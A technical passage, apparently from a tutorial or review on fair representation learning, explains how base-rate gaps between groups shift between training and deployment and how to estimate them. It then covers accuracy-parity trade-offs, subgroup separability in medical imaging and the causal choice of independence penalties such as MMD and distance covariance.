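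Lin and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a person is elderly, with gender as the sensitive attribute. When they split all the images at random, five fairness methods had demographic parity gaps of 0.07 to 0.09. When they tested on a style left out of training, six methods, most of them designed for such shifts, had gaps of roughly 0.13 to 0.15. The comparison is rough, because the methods differ and a sketch differs from a photograph in much more than c. Some of the change in c may even come from the labelling, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge can be subjective. Age and race are presumably harder to judge from a sketch than from a photograph.

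### Labels that exist only for selected people

A bank can observe repayment only for people it lent to, and an employer can observe job performance only for people it hired. The same problem affects the records of New York's stop, question and frisk programme described in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), which contain about a million stops but nothing about people the police did not stop. Officers could stop anyone on "reasonable suspicion", and they needed less evidence in a high-crime area.

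Such selection can create a base-rate gap where none exists. Let s₁ₐ be the probability that a positive member of group a enters the records, and s₀ₐ the same probability for a negative member. By Bayes' rule,

recorded base-rate odds = population base-rate odds × s₁ₐ/s₀ₐ.

Suppose that 5% of people in each group carry a weapon and that the police stop 20% of those who do. Among people without a weapon, they stop 5% of group 1 but only 1% of group 0. The recorded base rate is then 0.17 in group 1 and 0.51 in group 0. Group 1 therefore appears less likely to carry a weapon, and c is −0.34 in the records even though it is zero in the city.

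*Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) studies an extreme version, in which Y and A are almost indistinguishable in the labelled data and nearly independent at deployment. Its examples are police stops and mortgage approvals.

In the weapons example, selection depends only on Y and A, so P(X | Y, A) is the same in the records as in the city. Real officers cannot see Y. They act on place, time and appearance, which are part of X or related to it. Selection therefore usually changes P(X | Y, A) too, and equalized odds may not transfer. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) adjusted policies to be fair among people the police had stopped, then applied them to the whole of New York City. The equalized odds policy produced smaller disparities than the alternative, but the disparities were still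 significant. After every adjustment, non-white people remained at a disadvantage compared with white people.

### Estimating c from a labelled sample

Suppose that someone has labelled a random sample from the population on which the model will act. It contains n₁ people from group 1, of whom n₁₁ are positive, and n₀ people from group 0, of whom n₀₁ are positive. The estimate is

ĉ = n₁₁/n₁ − n₀₁/n₀.

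Roh and colleagues state this formula in a theorem, but their pseudocode divides each rate by the group's share a second time. With two groups of equal size, that would double the estimate, so the formula in the theorem is the one to implement.

The usual 95% interval relies on the normal approximation, with b̂₁ and b̂₀ as the two estimated base rates:

ĉ ± 1.96 · √( b̂₁(1−b̂₁)/n₁ + b̂₀(1−b̂₀)/n₀ )

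Roh and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality instead, which holds for any sample size and any base rate. For a group of size n, the probability that the estimated base rate is wrong by ε/2 or more is at most 2·exp(−nε²/2). Setting this to δ/2 for each group and adding the two probabilities (a union bound) gives

|ĉ − c| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε = √( 2·ln(4/δ) / n )

and n is the size of the smaller group. An error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability requires about 876 people from each group.

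Suppose each group has 500 people, with 260 positives in group 1 and 240 in group 0. Then ĉ is 0.04. The normal interval is about ±0.06, or −0.02 to 0.10, and the Hoeffding interval is about ±0.13, or −0.09 to 0.17. Both exclude the training gap of 0.4 in the running example, so the dependence has clearly changed. Both also include 0, so we can't tell whether it has disappeared. The normal interval is usually better when each group has a few dozen positives and negatives. The Hoeffding interval is safer for smaller counts, but it is very wide when positives are rare because it allows for the worst possible base rate.

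Roh and colleagues estimated c at 0.140 from 1,000 ACSIncome records, compared with 0.147 in the full data. A user should expect a larger error. If each sex supplied half of the records, the standard error would be about 0.03, and fewer than one in five samples would give an estimate this close.

The size of the smaller group largely determines the precision of ĉ. If group 0 supplies only 50 of 1,000 records, the normal interval can be as wide as ±0.14. Sampling equal numbers from each group avoids this problem without biasing ĉ, because c depends only on the rate within each group. Sampling by outcome, such as collecting equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, does bias ĉ because it changes the base rates in the sample.

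### Estimating base rates without labels

Labels often arrive late. A lender has the applications immediately but may wait years to find out who defaults. Asiaee and Aryan estimate each group's base rate from such unlabelled data in two ways. Both methods assume that P(X | Y, A) is the same as in training and require data on each person's group.

The simpler way is to invert the confusion matrix, the table of predictions against true targets. Under the shared assumption, a developer can measure each group's TPR and FPR on held-out training data and count the acceptance rate qₐ on the unlabelled data. Solving the acceptance-rate formula for the base rate gives

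bₐ = (qₐ − FPRₐ) / (TPRₐ − FPRₐ).

For the parity rule in the running example, the calculation is:

| | Acceptance rate at test | TPR | FPR | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 |
| Group 0 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 |

Treating the predictions as labels would give a gap of −0.2. The inversion gives the correct value, zero.

Dividing by TPR − FPR makes the estimate less precise. With 500 unlabelled people per group, the 95% interval for c is about ±0.12, twice as wide as with labels, even if TPR and FPR are known exactly. If the classifier were so weak that TPR − FPR was only 0.1, the interval would be about ±0.6, too wide to be useful.

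Expectation-maximisation uses the whole score instead of a yes-or-no decision. It needs a model whose score pᵢ is calibrated, meaning that among people with a score of 0.8 in the training population, 80% are positive. Write b_train for the group's base rate in training and b for the current estimate, which starts at b_train. Each round has two steps:

1. Correct every person's score for the current estimate: pᵢ′ = w₁pᵢ / (w₁pᵢ + w₀(1 − pᵢ)), where w₁ = b/b_train and w₀ = (1 − b)/(1 − b_train).
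2. Replace b with the average of the corrected scores pᵢ′.

The rounds continue until b stops changing. Asiaee and Aryan allow 50 rounds and stop when the change is below one in a million.

If we know only the parity rule's decision for each person in group 1 of the running example, the calibrated score is 0.91 for an accepted person and 0.49 for a rejected one. At test the rule accepts 40% of the group, so the first round gives a base rate estimate of 0.4 × 0.91 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.658. This is too high because the scores still assume a base rate of 0.7. The second round gives 0.622, and after about a dozen rounds the estimate is within 0.01 of the true value, 0.5.

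Asiaee and Aryan recommend expectation-maximisation for well-calibrated models and matrix inversion for models that may be misspecified. The two methods gave nearly identical results in their experiments, and about 500 unlabelled people per group were enough. However, Asiaee and Aryan had again built most of the shifts to satisfy the assumption.

### Checking whether P(X | Y, A) has changed

Schrouff and colleagues represent a shift as arrows from a variable S, which indicates the dataset, to the sensitive attribute A, the target Y and the input X. When Y and A cause X, the stability assumption allows arrows from S to Y and A but not to X. Once we know a person's target and group, knowing their dataset should therefore give us no more information about the input.

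Labels from both datasets make it possible to test whether P(X | Y, A) has changed. The easiest check is to compare each group's TPR and FPR with the training values. With 250 labelled positives, the TPR is accurate to about ±0.06. A more sensitive check is to train a classifier to distinguish training records from test records, separately within each combination of target and group. If P(X | Y, A) has not changed, the classifier cannot do better than chance on new records. For a fair representation R, it makes sense to run this check on R instead of X, because the guarantee only needs P(R | Y, A) to stay fixed and a good encoder may discard whatever changed.

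Pooling the four combinations of Y and A would make the test invalid, because a change in their sizes alone changes the overall distribution of X. Roh and colleagues pooled them when they compared the principal components of the inputs in Adult and ACSIncome, so their comparison shows that the distribution of X changed, but not whether P(X | Y, A) did.

Differences between datasets in how well a feature predicts the target can also suggest that P(X | Y, A) differs between them. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) measured how much various features reduce the error in predicting income, compared with predicting the same value for everyone. In Hawaii, age reduces the error about 3.5 times as much for white workers as for non-white workers, the highest ratio of any state. This variation between states does not prove that P(X | Y, A) differs, because the reduction in error also depends on the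 base rate.

Without deployment labels, one can only check whether the data fit the assumption that each group's deployment inputs are a mixture of its training positives and negatives, in proportions b and 1 − b. An estimated base rate b well outside 0 to 1 shows that the assumption fails, as do clearly different estimates from different thresholds or classifiers.

Passing this check is weak evidence. Suppose that group 1's base rate is still 0.7, but a new scanner lowers all of its scores by 0.4 standard deviations. With the normally distributed score from the running example, the parity rule's threshold now accepts 37% of the group and the equal-error rule's threshold accepts 48%. Inverting the confusion matrix gives base-rate estimates of 0.44 and 0.45, which agree closely but are far too low. A few hundred labels would be enough to detect the problem, since the parity rule's TPR has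 dropped from 0.65 to 0.49.

Some changes cannot be detected from unlabelled data. If a hospital adopts a broader definition of a disease but sees the same patients as before, the true base rates rise while the distribution of X within each group stays the same. Both methods will therefore find no change in the base rates, however many patients they use.

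## Deciding whether to remove group information at all

A developer who has estimated how the base-rate gap c will change still has to decide whether removing group information is worth the lost accuracy. Every method that achieves demographic parity loses at least a minimum amount of accuracy, which depends on c.

### The price of demographic parity

Let E₁ and E₀ be the error rates in the two groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that any predictor satisfying demographic parity has

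E₁ + E₀ ≥ |c|.

The proof compares each group's acceptance rate with its base rate. These differ by at most the group's error rate, because a correct prediction adds the same amount to both. Under parity, both groups have the same acceptance rate, so one base rate is within E₁ of that rate and the other is within E₀. The base rates therefore differ by at most E₁ + E₀. If the acceptance rates differ by g, the lower bound on E₁ + E₀ falls from |c| to |c| − g.

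At least one group therefore has an error rate of |c|/2 or more. The bound does not depend on group sizes, so a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. If a minority makes up 5% of the population and all the error from a gap of 0.4 falls on it, the overall error rate rises by only 0.02.

In the running example, c is 0.4 in training and the groups are equally large, so no predictor with parity can be more than 80% accurate, even if the input determines Y. In that case, the best parity predictor accepts half of each group, which means rejecting two sevenths of the positives in group 1 and accepting two sevenths of the negatives in group 0. The earlier parity rule, which uses a noisier score, has an error rate of 29% in each group.

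At test time, c is zero and the bound disappears, but a fixed predictor keeps making the same kinds of error. The best parity predictor from training is then 86% accurate and has a parity gap of 0.29, while a perfect predictor would satisfy parity.

Roh and colleagues show that if the group sizes and the overall share of positives stay fixed, a higher correlation between Y and A worsens the best achievable trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. This result does not carry over to equalized odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies at any correlation. But real classifiers are imperfect, and in the paper's simulations a higher correlation also worsened the trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds.

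The bound gives the minimum error, and the actual error depends on the data and on how strongly training removes group information. In 2019, Zhao and Gordon trained networks on the Adult dataset with an adversary that tried to predict sex from the representation. The base rates were 0.31 for men and 0.11 for women.

| Weight on the adversary | Parity gap | E₁ + E₀ | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
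| None (ordinary training) | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.201 |

Increasing the weight up to 5 removed most of the parity gap and added few errors. Raising it from 5 to 50 improved parity almost no further and added far more errors than all the earlier increases combined.

In 2026 Parikh and colleagues found larger losses in predictive performance with a method that removes group information more thoroughly. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Training towards marginal independence lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.79 on Adult, from 0.90 to 0.71 on Dutch and from 0.85 to 0.67 on Communities and Crime. Training towards class-conditional independence gave AUCs of 0.86, 0.89 and 0.85 on the same datasets.

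### Target features, group features and three causes of bias

Jones and colleagues ask more broadly when removing group information can improve performance. They distinguish the true condition Z from the recorded target Y, which may be mislabelled. They also split the input into target-related features X_Z, which Z causes, and group-related features X_A, which the sensitive attribute A causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, if A is race, X_Z might be the pixels that show the lesion and X_A the pigmentation of the skin.

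They call a distribution unbiased if X_A says nothing more about Y once we know X_Z:

P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

Three kinds of difference between groups can violate this condition. The examples come from *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025).

| Cause of bias | What differs between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | X_Z given Z | Referral policies differ by location, so patients in one place have their ultrasound scan at a later stage of the disease |
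| Prevalence | Z | Unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common in one racial group |
| Annotation | Y given Z | A language model extracts labels from radiology reports and does so less accurately in one language |

The running example has a prevalence difference, while the earlier case in which the records mislabel a fifth of one group's positives has an annotation difference.

"Biased" is a technical term here, and a biased distribution is not necessarily unfair. Breast cancer, for example, is much rarer in men than in women, and a doctor who ignored this would make worse diagnoses. Jones and colleagues assume for their analysis that differences between groups are spurious and should be removed, but they leave that judgement to experts in each application. Those experts cannot decide from data alone because, as Jones and Glocker point out, opposite causal accounts can fit the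 same training data equally well and call for opposite approaches.

### Why removal cannot be both effective and harmless on i.i.d. data

The original aim of fair representations was to remove group information and keep the rest. Jones and colleagues turn this aim into two definitions. Here, R_ord is the representation that ordinary training produces, R_fair is one that is marginally independent of A, and I is mutual information.

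- **Effectiveness:** in the training distribution, removal takes out information about A that ordinary training would have kept, so I(A; R_ord) > I(A; R_fair) = 0.
- **Harmlessness:** in the test distribution, the fair representation contains as much information about the target as the whole input, so I(Y; R_fair) = I(Y; X_Z, X_A).

Their theorem states that no representation can have both properties if the training and test distributions are identical. The proof has five steps:

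1. A fair representation can depend only on X_Z, because X_A carries information about A.
2. Ordinary training keeps the features that help to predict Y and ignores the others. It therefore uses X_A exactly when the training distribution is biased.
3. Suppose that removal is effective. Then R_ord contained information about A, so by step 2 the training distribution is biased.
4. Suppose that removal is harmless. The information in the whole input splits into I(Y; X_Z) + I(Y; X_A | X_Z). By step 1, R_fair is a function of X_Z and cannot contain more than the first term. The second term must then be zero, which means that the test distribution is unbiased.
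5. One distribution cannot be both biased and unbiased, so the two properties cannot hold together.

Anyone who removes group information to improve performance is assuming that a bias in the training data will be absent at deployment. Jones and colleagues use this to explain why removing it did not consistently improve on ordinary training in several benchmarks with randomly split data.

Two of the steps rest on assumptions that can fail. Step 2 assumes an ideal learner with unlimited data. A network trained on too few examples may pick up group features even when they are useless, and removing group information could then help by restricting what the network can learn. Jones and colleagues doubt that this matters much for large models trained to convergence.

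A more basic problem with Step 1 is that an encoder can use X_A without revealing A. Suppose the target is an abnormally fast heart rate, which half of the toddlers and half of the adults in a dataset have. A rate of 110 beats per minute is normal for a toddler but fast for an adult. An encoder that outputs only whether the rate is fast for the person's age has to use age, but its output is independent of age group and keeps all the input's information about the target. If ordinary training had stored heart rate and age separately, this encoder would be both effective and harmless on i.i.d. data.

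The exception applies only when the groups have equal base rates. If base rates differ and the input reveals the group, a representation that keeps all the information about Y can reproduce P(Y=1 | X). The average of this probability within each group is that group's base rate, so it differs between groups and the representation cannot be independent of A. Even where the exception applies, removing group information does not improve on the best possible i.i.d. performance, because no function of the input contains more information about Y than the input does.

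### When base rates differ, the target itself reveals the group

When prevalence differs between groups, discarding X_A does not make a representation marginally independent of group, because the features in X_Z reflect the condition, which is more common in one group. In the running example's training data, 70% of positive people are in group 1, so even a representation containing only the true target would let someone guess a positive person's group correctly 70% of the time.

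An encoder therefore has to discard some information about the target to reach marginal independence. If R is independent of A, then I(Y; R) can be no larger than H(Y | A), the uncertainty about Y that remains once we know the group. In the running example, the target contains 1 bit and H(Y | A) is 0.88 bits in training, so any encoder that reaches independence loses at least 0.12 bits. At test, Y and A are independent, so the limit is the full 1 bit and discarding information about the target no longer serves a purpose.

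For the same reason, a probe that recovers the group does not show that a model uses the group as a shortcut. On the Dutch dataset, Parikh and colleagues' probes for the sensitive attribute scored 0.77 on a model with ordinary training and 0.68 on one trained towards class-conditional independence, even though the second model came close to equalized odds. Much of what such a probe finds may be information about the target.

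### What removal can gain when the association changes

The running example also shows how removing group information can help. Suppose the input reveals each person's group as well as the normally distributed score used earlier. The most accurate classifier on the training data uses a low threshold for group 1, where positives are common, and a high one for group 0. It has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.45 in group 1, and a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.10 in group 0.

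| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test | Parity gap in training | Gap in TPR and in FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Equal-error rule | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Parity rule | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.20 |

Of the three rules, the one from ordinary training is the most accurate on the training distribution and the least accurate on the test distribution. An i.i.d. benchmark would rank the three in nearly the reverse of their order at deployment.

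If the input does not reveal the group, ordinary training has to use one threshold for everyone, and the best one is that of the equal-error rule. The shift then does no damage, and removing group information has no benefit. The possible benefit of removal therefore depends on how well one can predict A from the input, which Jones and colleagues call subgroup separability.

### Subgroup separability

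Jones and Glocker explain its role by splitting a model's prediction into group-specific ones:

P(Y | x) = Σ_a P(Y | x, A=a) · P(A=a | x)

If the input x identifies the group, one of the weights P(A=a | x) is close to 1, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If x contains no information about the group, the weights equal the group shares, and everyone gets the same blend of the rules.

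Suppose two groups have the same size and true base rate, but annotators mislabel half of the positives in group 1. If the model can tell the groups apart, an image that clearly shows the disease should get a score of 0.5 in group 1 and 1 in group 0. If it cannot, the score is 0.75 in both groups, and a threshold of 0.5 still classifies the image correctly. Low separability protects group 1 because the model applies the same rule to its members as to people whose labels are accurate.

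To measure separability, one trains a classifier to predict A from the input and computes its AUC on new data. Jones and Glocker did this for eleven combinations of a medical image dataset and a sensitive attribute:

| Images | Datasets | AUC for predicting the group |
|---|---|---|
| Retina | PAPILA | Sex 0.64, age 0.81 |
| Skin | HAM10000 | Sex 0.72, age 0.80 |
| Skin | Fitzpatrick17k | Skin type 0.89 |
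| Chest X-ray | CheXpert | Age 0.92, race 0.94, sex 0.98 |
| Chest X-ray | MIMIC | Age 0.93, race 0.95, sex 0.99 |

They then mislabelled a quarter of the positives in one group and tested the resulting models on clean labels. When separability was below an AUC of 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unharmed.

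Stanley, Mehta and Roschewitz (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, found a similar dependence in mammograms. They simulated label bias either in groups defined by scanner manufacturer, which a model can tell apart, or in artificial groups that it cannot. How the learned features shifted depended on the affected group's separability and relative size. Performance also depended on whether they used clean validation labels to choose the threshold.

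A model may not use group information even when the group can be predicted from its inputs with a high AUC. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied a group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, keeping the total fixed, and measured how accuracy on that group changed. In MIMIC, accuracy on older patients was the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any, although a classifier trained for the purpose can predict age group from these images with an AUC of 0.93. In HAM10000, however, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

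Alloula and colleagues attribute such differences to how far apart the groups are in the pre-trained model's representation. They prove that, when only the last layer changes, groups with similar representations within each target value cannot be very sensitive to their shares of the data. They study rebalancing and do not test removal, but their work suggests measuring group separability in both the input and the representation, for positives and negatives separately.

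### A test with known biases

Jones and colleagues tested removal on the same eleven combinations. They treated the original datasets as unbiased and created three biased versions of each by altering half of the positive images in group 1. Depending on the attribute, this group was women, non-white patients, people aged 60 or over, or people with darker skin. They reduced the sharpness of the images to create a presentation difference, deleted them to create a prevalence difference, and relabelled them as negative to create an annotation difference.

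They trained a standard image network (ResNet18) on each version in three ways: ordinary training, an adversarial method for marginal independence, and a class-conditional method from *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019). Eleven combinations, four versions of the data, three methods and five random seeds make 660 training runs. The test set was always unbiased.

When the training data were unbiased too, marginal removal never clearly improved accuracy for either group, as the theorem predicts. Losses were largest where separability was lowest. Jones and colleagues suggest that when separability is low, the features that indicate the group are more entangled with those that indicate the disease, so removing one damages the other.

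With biased training data, removing group information helped group 1 only under presentation differences and only where separability was high. The gains were a few percentage points at most, while losses at low separability could be well over ten points. In the presentation case, only images from group 1 were artificially blurred. Removal plausibly helped because an encoder that hides the group also has to ignore the blur, which would otherwise be a misleading sign of disease.

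Averaged over the three biases, the benefit of removal rose with separability. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.600 for group 0 (p = 0.0099) and 0.564 for group 1 (p = 0.0165). The 11 combinations form 55 pairs, and a τ of 0.600 means that the more separable combination benefited more from removal in 44 pairs and less in 11.

This evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The six most separable combinations are all chest X-rays, and the other five are all skin or retinal images, so the type of image could explain part of the pattern. The eleven results are also not independent, since several use the same images. The adversary had the same weight on every dataset, which may have been too high where there was little group information to remove.

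The class-conditional method showed the same trends, with a τ of 0.673 for group 0 and 0.600 for group 1, and it also did badly at low separability. Equalized odds transfers when only base rates change, but that guarantee is of little use if the encoder has lost much of its ability to detect disease.

Neither method helped much under prevalence differences, although the running example shows a gain, perhaps because the bias was too small. Deleting half of a group's positives lowers its base rate from b to b/(2 − b), a drop of at most 0.17. If the training gap in the running example were 0.17 instead of 0.4, with the two base rates still symmetric around 0.5, ordinary training would lose less than one percentage point at test compared with the equal-error rule. An imperfect removal method could easily lose more than that.

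The annotation results are harder to explain. Hiding the group should have protected group 1 from its wrong labels in the chest X-rays, according to the reasoning about separability, but it brought little benefit. The original datasets may already have been biased. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that injected biases are unlikely to capture the complexity of real ones, and that anyone who had an unbiased dataset could simply train on it.

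### Causal structures in which fairness and robustness agree

Removing group information is most justified when the association between Y and A changes a great deal. In Makar and D'Amour's 2022 chest X-ray experiment, for example, the association between pneumonia and sex could even reverse. The sexes are also easy to tell apart in chest X-rays, and the best of their fairness penalties gave a much more stable model than ordinary training.

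Their theory explains why this need not be a sacrifice. They assume that the target Y and the group A both cause the input, and that some part of the input, X*, captures all of Y's influence on the input and none of A's. Among all predictors whose average loss stays the same when the association between Y and A changes, the best is E[Y | X*], and it satisfies equalized odds. The most accurate predictor on the training distribution generally violates equalized odds, so requiring fairness lowers accuracy there. But someone who needs stable performance has to accept that lower accuracy anyway, and requiring equalized odds does not reduce it further.

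The result also requires the training data to include every combination of target and group found at deployment. For example, if the training data contain no healthy women, the model cannot learn what healthy women look like, whatever penalty is used.

Makar and D'Amour's result is consistent with the futility theorem, which applies when the training and test distributions are identical. Their result covers a family of test distributions and involves some loss of performance on the one seen in training.

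Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, show that the right kind of independence depends on the direction of causation. They start from the requirement that a prediction should not change if A had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Nobody can observe such alternatives directly, but the requirement implies an independence that one can check in ordinary data:

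| Causal structure | Why Y and A are associated | Independence implied |
|---|---|---|
| Y causes X (a disease causes the findings on an X-ray) | Any non-causal reason | Predictions independent of A given Y |
| X causes Y (the text of a review causes readers to find it helpful) | A common cause | Predictions independent of A |
| X causes Y | Selection into the data | Predictions independent of A given Y, if the association is purely spurious |

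The same requirement implies demographic parity in some problems and equalized odds in others. The reverse does not hold, so a model can satisfy the relevant criterion and still respond to A. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best predictor meeting the requirement in training remains the best such predictor in a new population with the same causal structure and overall share of positives. When X causes Y, this result needs further conditions, including that the association is purely spurious.

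The test of the theory used Amazon reviews and BERT, a language model from 2018. In place of a demographic group, A was the review's star rating, high or low. For the causal direction, the target was whether readers found the review helpful. For the reverse direction, the target was whether the product was tagged "Clothing", since the type of product affects what people write about it. The model was trained with c = −0.4 and tested with other values.

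Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as c moved towards positive values, and for helpfulness it was worse than chance at c = 0.6. The penalty that matched the causal structure made models more robust but somewhat less accurate on the training distribution. The wrong penalty could increase the sensitivity it was supposed to prevent. When Y caused the text, penalizing marginal dependence made models more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

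In the medical images that Jones and colleagues used, the disease causes the findings. Marginal removal was therefore the wrong choice for the prevalence differences, and its poor results there are unsurprising. But the class-conditional method, which fits this causal structure, followed the same trends. Choosing a method that fits the causal structure is not enough if the bias is small or the removal method is crude.

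*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) compared radiology models across datasets from several parts of the world. It reports that models that use demographic attributes as shortcuts are less fair, and that removing the shortcuts improves fairness on i.i.d. data, but that this fairness does not transfer to data from new hospitals. The improvement on i.i.d. data is compatible with the futility theorem, since a method can narrow the gaps between groups without improving performance for any of them.

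### When parity is the goal

All of these arguments are about how removal affects performance. For an organisation that needs parity in its own right, removal can be justified even if it reduces performance, and the organisation can weigh the loss implied by Zhao and Gordon's bound against the benefit of parity. Jones and colleagues take no position on whether that goal is legitimate.

Parity may also require fewer real errors than the bound suggests, because the bound counts errors against the recorded target. If both groups in the running example truly have a base rate of 0.5, and the training gap of 0.4 comes entirely from biased labels, then parity requires no real errors. Some of the errors counted in the bound would be correct predictions compared with incorrect labels.

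People who object mainly to one group receiving worse predictions may prefer accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in both groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* points out that a perfect predictor satisfies accuracy parity even when base rates differ. Zhao and Gordon prove that making the two groups' representations similar helps achieve it if there is little noise and the best decision rules for the groups are alike. In their Adult experiment, however, the difference in error rates fell only from 0.115 with ordinary training to 0.112 with the strongest adversary, while the demographic parity gap fell by 85%.

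### A decision procedure

1. **Settle the goal.** If equal acceptance rates are the goal, aim for marginal independence, use |c| to estimate the minimum cost, and plan to correct the model when base rates change. If performance is the goal, continue.
2. **Ask whether the association will change.** If deployment data will resemble the training data, use ordinary training. Removal cannot improve on it except perhaps when data are scarce.
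3. **Identify the cause of the bias.** Ask someone who knows how the data arose whether groups differ in presentation, prevalence or annotation, and whether the difference is spurious. Keep differences that are real and relevant.
4. **Measure separability.** Train a classifier to predict A from the input, and a probe to predict it from the representation within each target value. If both do poorly, prefer ordinary training. In the medical image experiments, trouble from biased labels began at an AUC of about 0.9, but other kinds of data may have a different threshold.
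5. **Match the independence to the causal structure.** If the target causes the input, use class-conditional independence. If the input causes the target and a common cause links Y and A, use marginal independence.
6. **Compare the result with ordinary training.** Use test data with the values of c expected at deployment, and check the accuracy of each group separately. Keep the fair representation only if its gains there justify any loss for either group.

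## Removing group information with statistical penalties and adversaries

To remove group information from a representation R, a developer adds a fairness term to the training objective. This term must decrease as R becomes independent of the sensitive attribute A, and its value and gradients must be computable on a batch of perhaps 128 examples. A statistical penalty calculates the term with a formula, while an adversarial method trains a second network to predict A from R and uses that network's success as the term.

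### Penalties that compare distances

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how alike people are within groups and between groups. A kernel k turns distance into similarity. A common choice is k(r, r′) = exp(−‖r − r′‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. Then

MMD² = (average k within group 1) + (average k within group 0) − 2 · (average k between groups).

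If R has the same distribution in both groups, two people from the same group are on average as similar as two people from different groups, so the terms cancel. With this kernel, MMD is zero only in that case. But MMD is tiny whatever the encoder does if the width σ is far too small, which makes nearly all similarities close to 0, or far too large, which makes them all close to 1.

MMD is an integral probability metric (Kong, Kim and Kim, 2025, *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*). Each metric of this kind is the largest difference between the two groups' averages of v(R) over a given set of functions v. The Wasserstein distance is another example, where the set contains all functions with a slope of at most 1.

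Distance covariance has no kernel width to choose. It measures whether people who are far apart in R also tend to be far apart in A:

DC(R, A) = E[‖R − R′‖ · |A − A′|] − 2 · E[‖R − R′‖ · |A − A″|] + E‖R − R′‖ · E|A − A′|,

where (R′, A′) and (R″, A″) belong to two other people drawn at random. It is zero exactly when R and A are independent.

On a batch, the estimate is an average over all sets of four people. Write a_ij for the distance between persons i and j in A, and b_ij for their distance in R. A set of four contributes

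¼ · Σ a_ij b_ij + (1/24) · (Σ a_ij)(Σ b_ij) − ¼ · Σ_i (Σ_j a_ij)(Σ_j b_ij),

with each pair counted in both orders. Suppose that R is a single number, equal to 3 and 2 for two people in group 1 and to 1 and 0 for two people in group 0. The formula gives 4 + 6.67 − 10 = 0.67. If group 1 has 3 and 1 instead, and group 0 has 2 and 0, it gives 3 + 6.67 − 10 = −0.33. The third way of splitting these numbers into two pairs also gives −0.33, so the average over all three is zero, as it should be when the split has nothing to do with R. Negative values on single batches are just noise.

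The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) adds up the squared covariances between functions of R and functions of A, using enough functions to detect any kind of dependence. Distance covariance is a version of it with kernels built from distances. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, a theorem in *Deep Fair Learning* also implies that

DC = 4p²(1 − p)² · MMD²,

if MMD uses such a distance kernel. With two groups, then, these penalties measure much the same thing, but distance covariance adds a factor that depends on group size. The factor is 0.25 for equal groups and 0.009 when one group makes up 5% of the data, so the same difference between the groups costs 28 times less.

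Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, simplify HSIC by applying functions only to A. This lets them solve for the best encoder of a certain type directly, without gradient descent. This simplification relies on the variables involved being roughly jointly normal. When they are not, the measure detects only whether the average of R depends on A.

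### Adding a penalty to the loss

*Deep Fair Learning* trains an encoder and a classifier together to minimise

L_task + λ · DC(R, A | Y) − μ · DC(R, Y).

The second term is a weighted average of the distance covariances within each target value, so it encourages class-conditional independence, which still holds after base rates change if P(X | Y, A) stays fixed. Without the condition on Y, the term becomes a marginal penalty, whose guarantee does not hold after such a change. The third term favors representations R that carry information about Y. For each batch, the program encodes the inputs, computes the three terms and updates both networks with one gradient step.

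The average weights each target value by the number of sets of four examples it has in the batch, which is roughly proportional to the fourth power of its share. A target value with fewer than four examples contributes nothing. If 10% of patients have a disease, the positives get about 0.015% of the weight, so the penalty controls the gap in false positive rates but has little effect on the gap in true positive rates. Equal weights would fix this, but they make the penalty depend heavily on a few positive cases.

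To test whether the encoder could be reused, the researchers froze it, discarded the classifier and trained a new one with no fairness term. The task was to recognise wavy hair in celebrity photographs, with gender as the sensitive attribute A. The new classifier kept most of the fairness gain. A combined measure of the gaps in true and false positive rates was 29 points after ordinary training, 3.5 with the original fair classifier and 5.5 with the new one.

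The fair sufficient representations of Zhou and colleagues use distance covariance for both goals:

−α · DC(R, Y) + (1 − α) · DC(R, A) + λ · D,

where D measures how far R is from a standard normal distribution. This is a marginal method. The term D fixes the scale of R, which matters more than it may seem. Distance covariance is proportional to that scale, so an encoder that divides every representation by ten also divides the penalty by ten, and removes no information at all. *Deep Fair Learning* clips each coordinate of R to between −10 and 10, which stops R from growing but not from shrinking. Only the reward for dependence on Y and the classifier's own needs work against that.

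### Adversaries

An adversarial method trains an encoder f, a classifier g and an adversary h on the minimax objective

min over f and g, max over h: L_task(g(f(X)), Y) − λ · L_A(h(f(X)), A).

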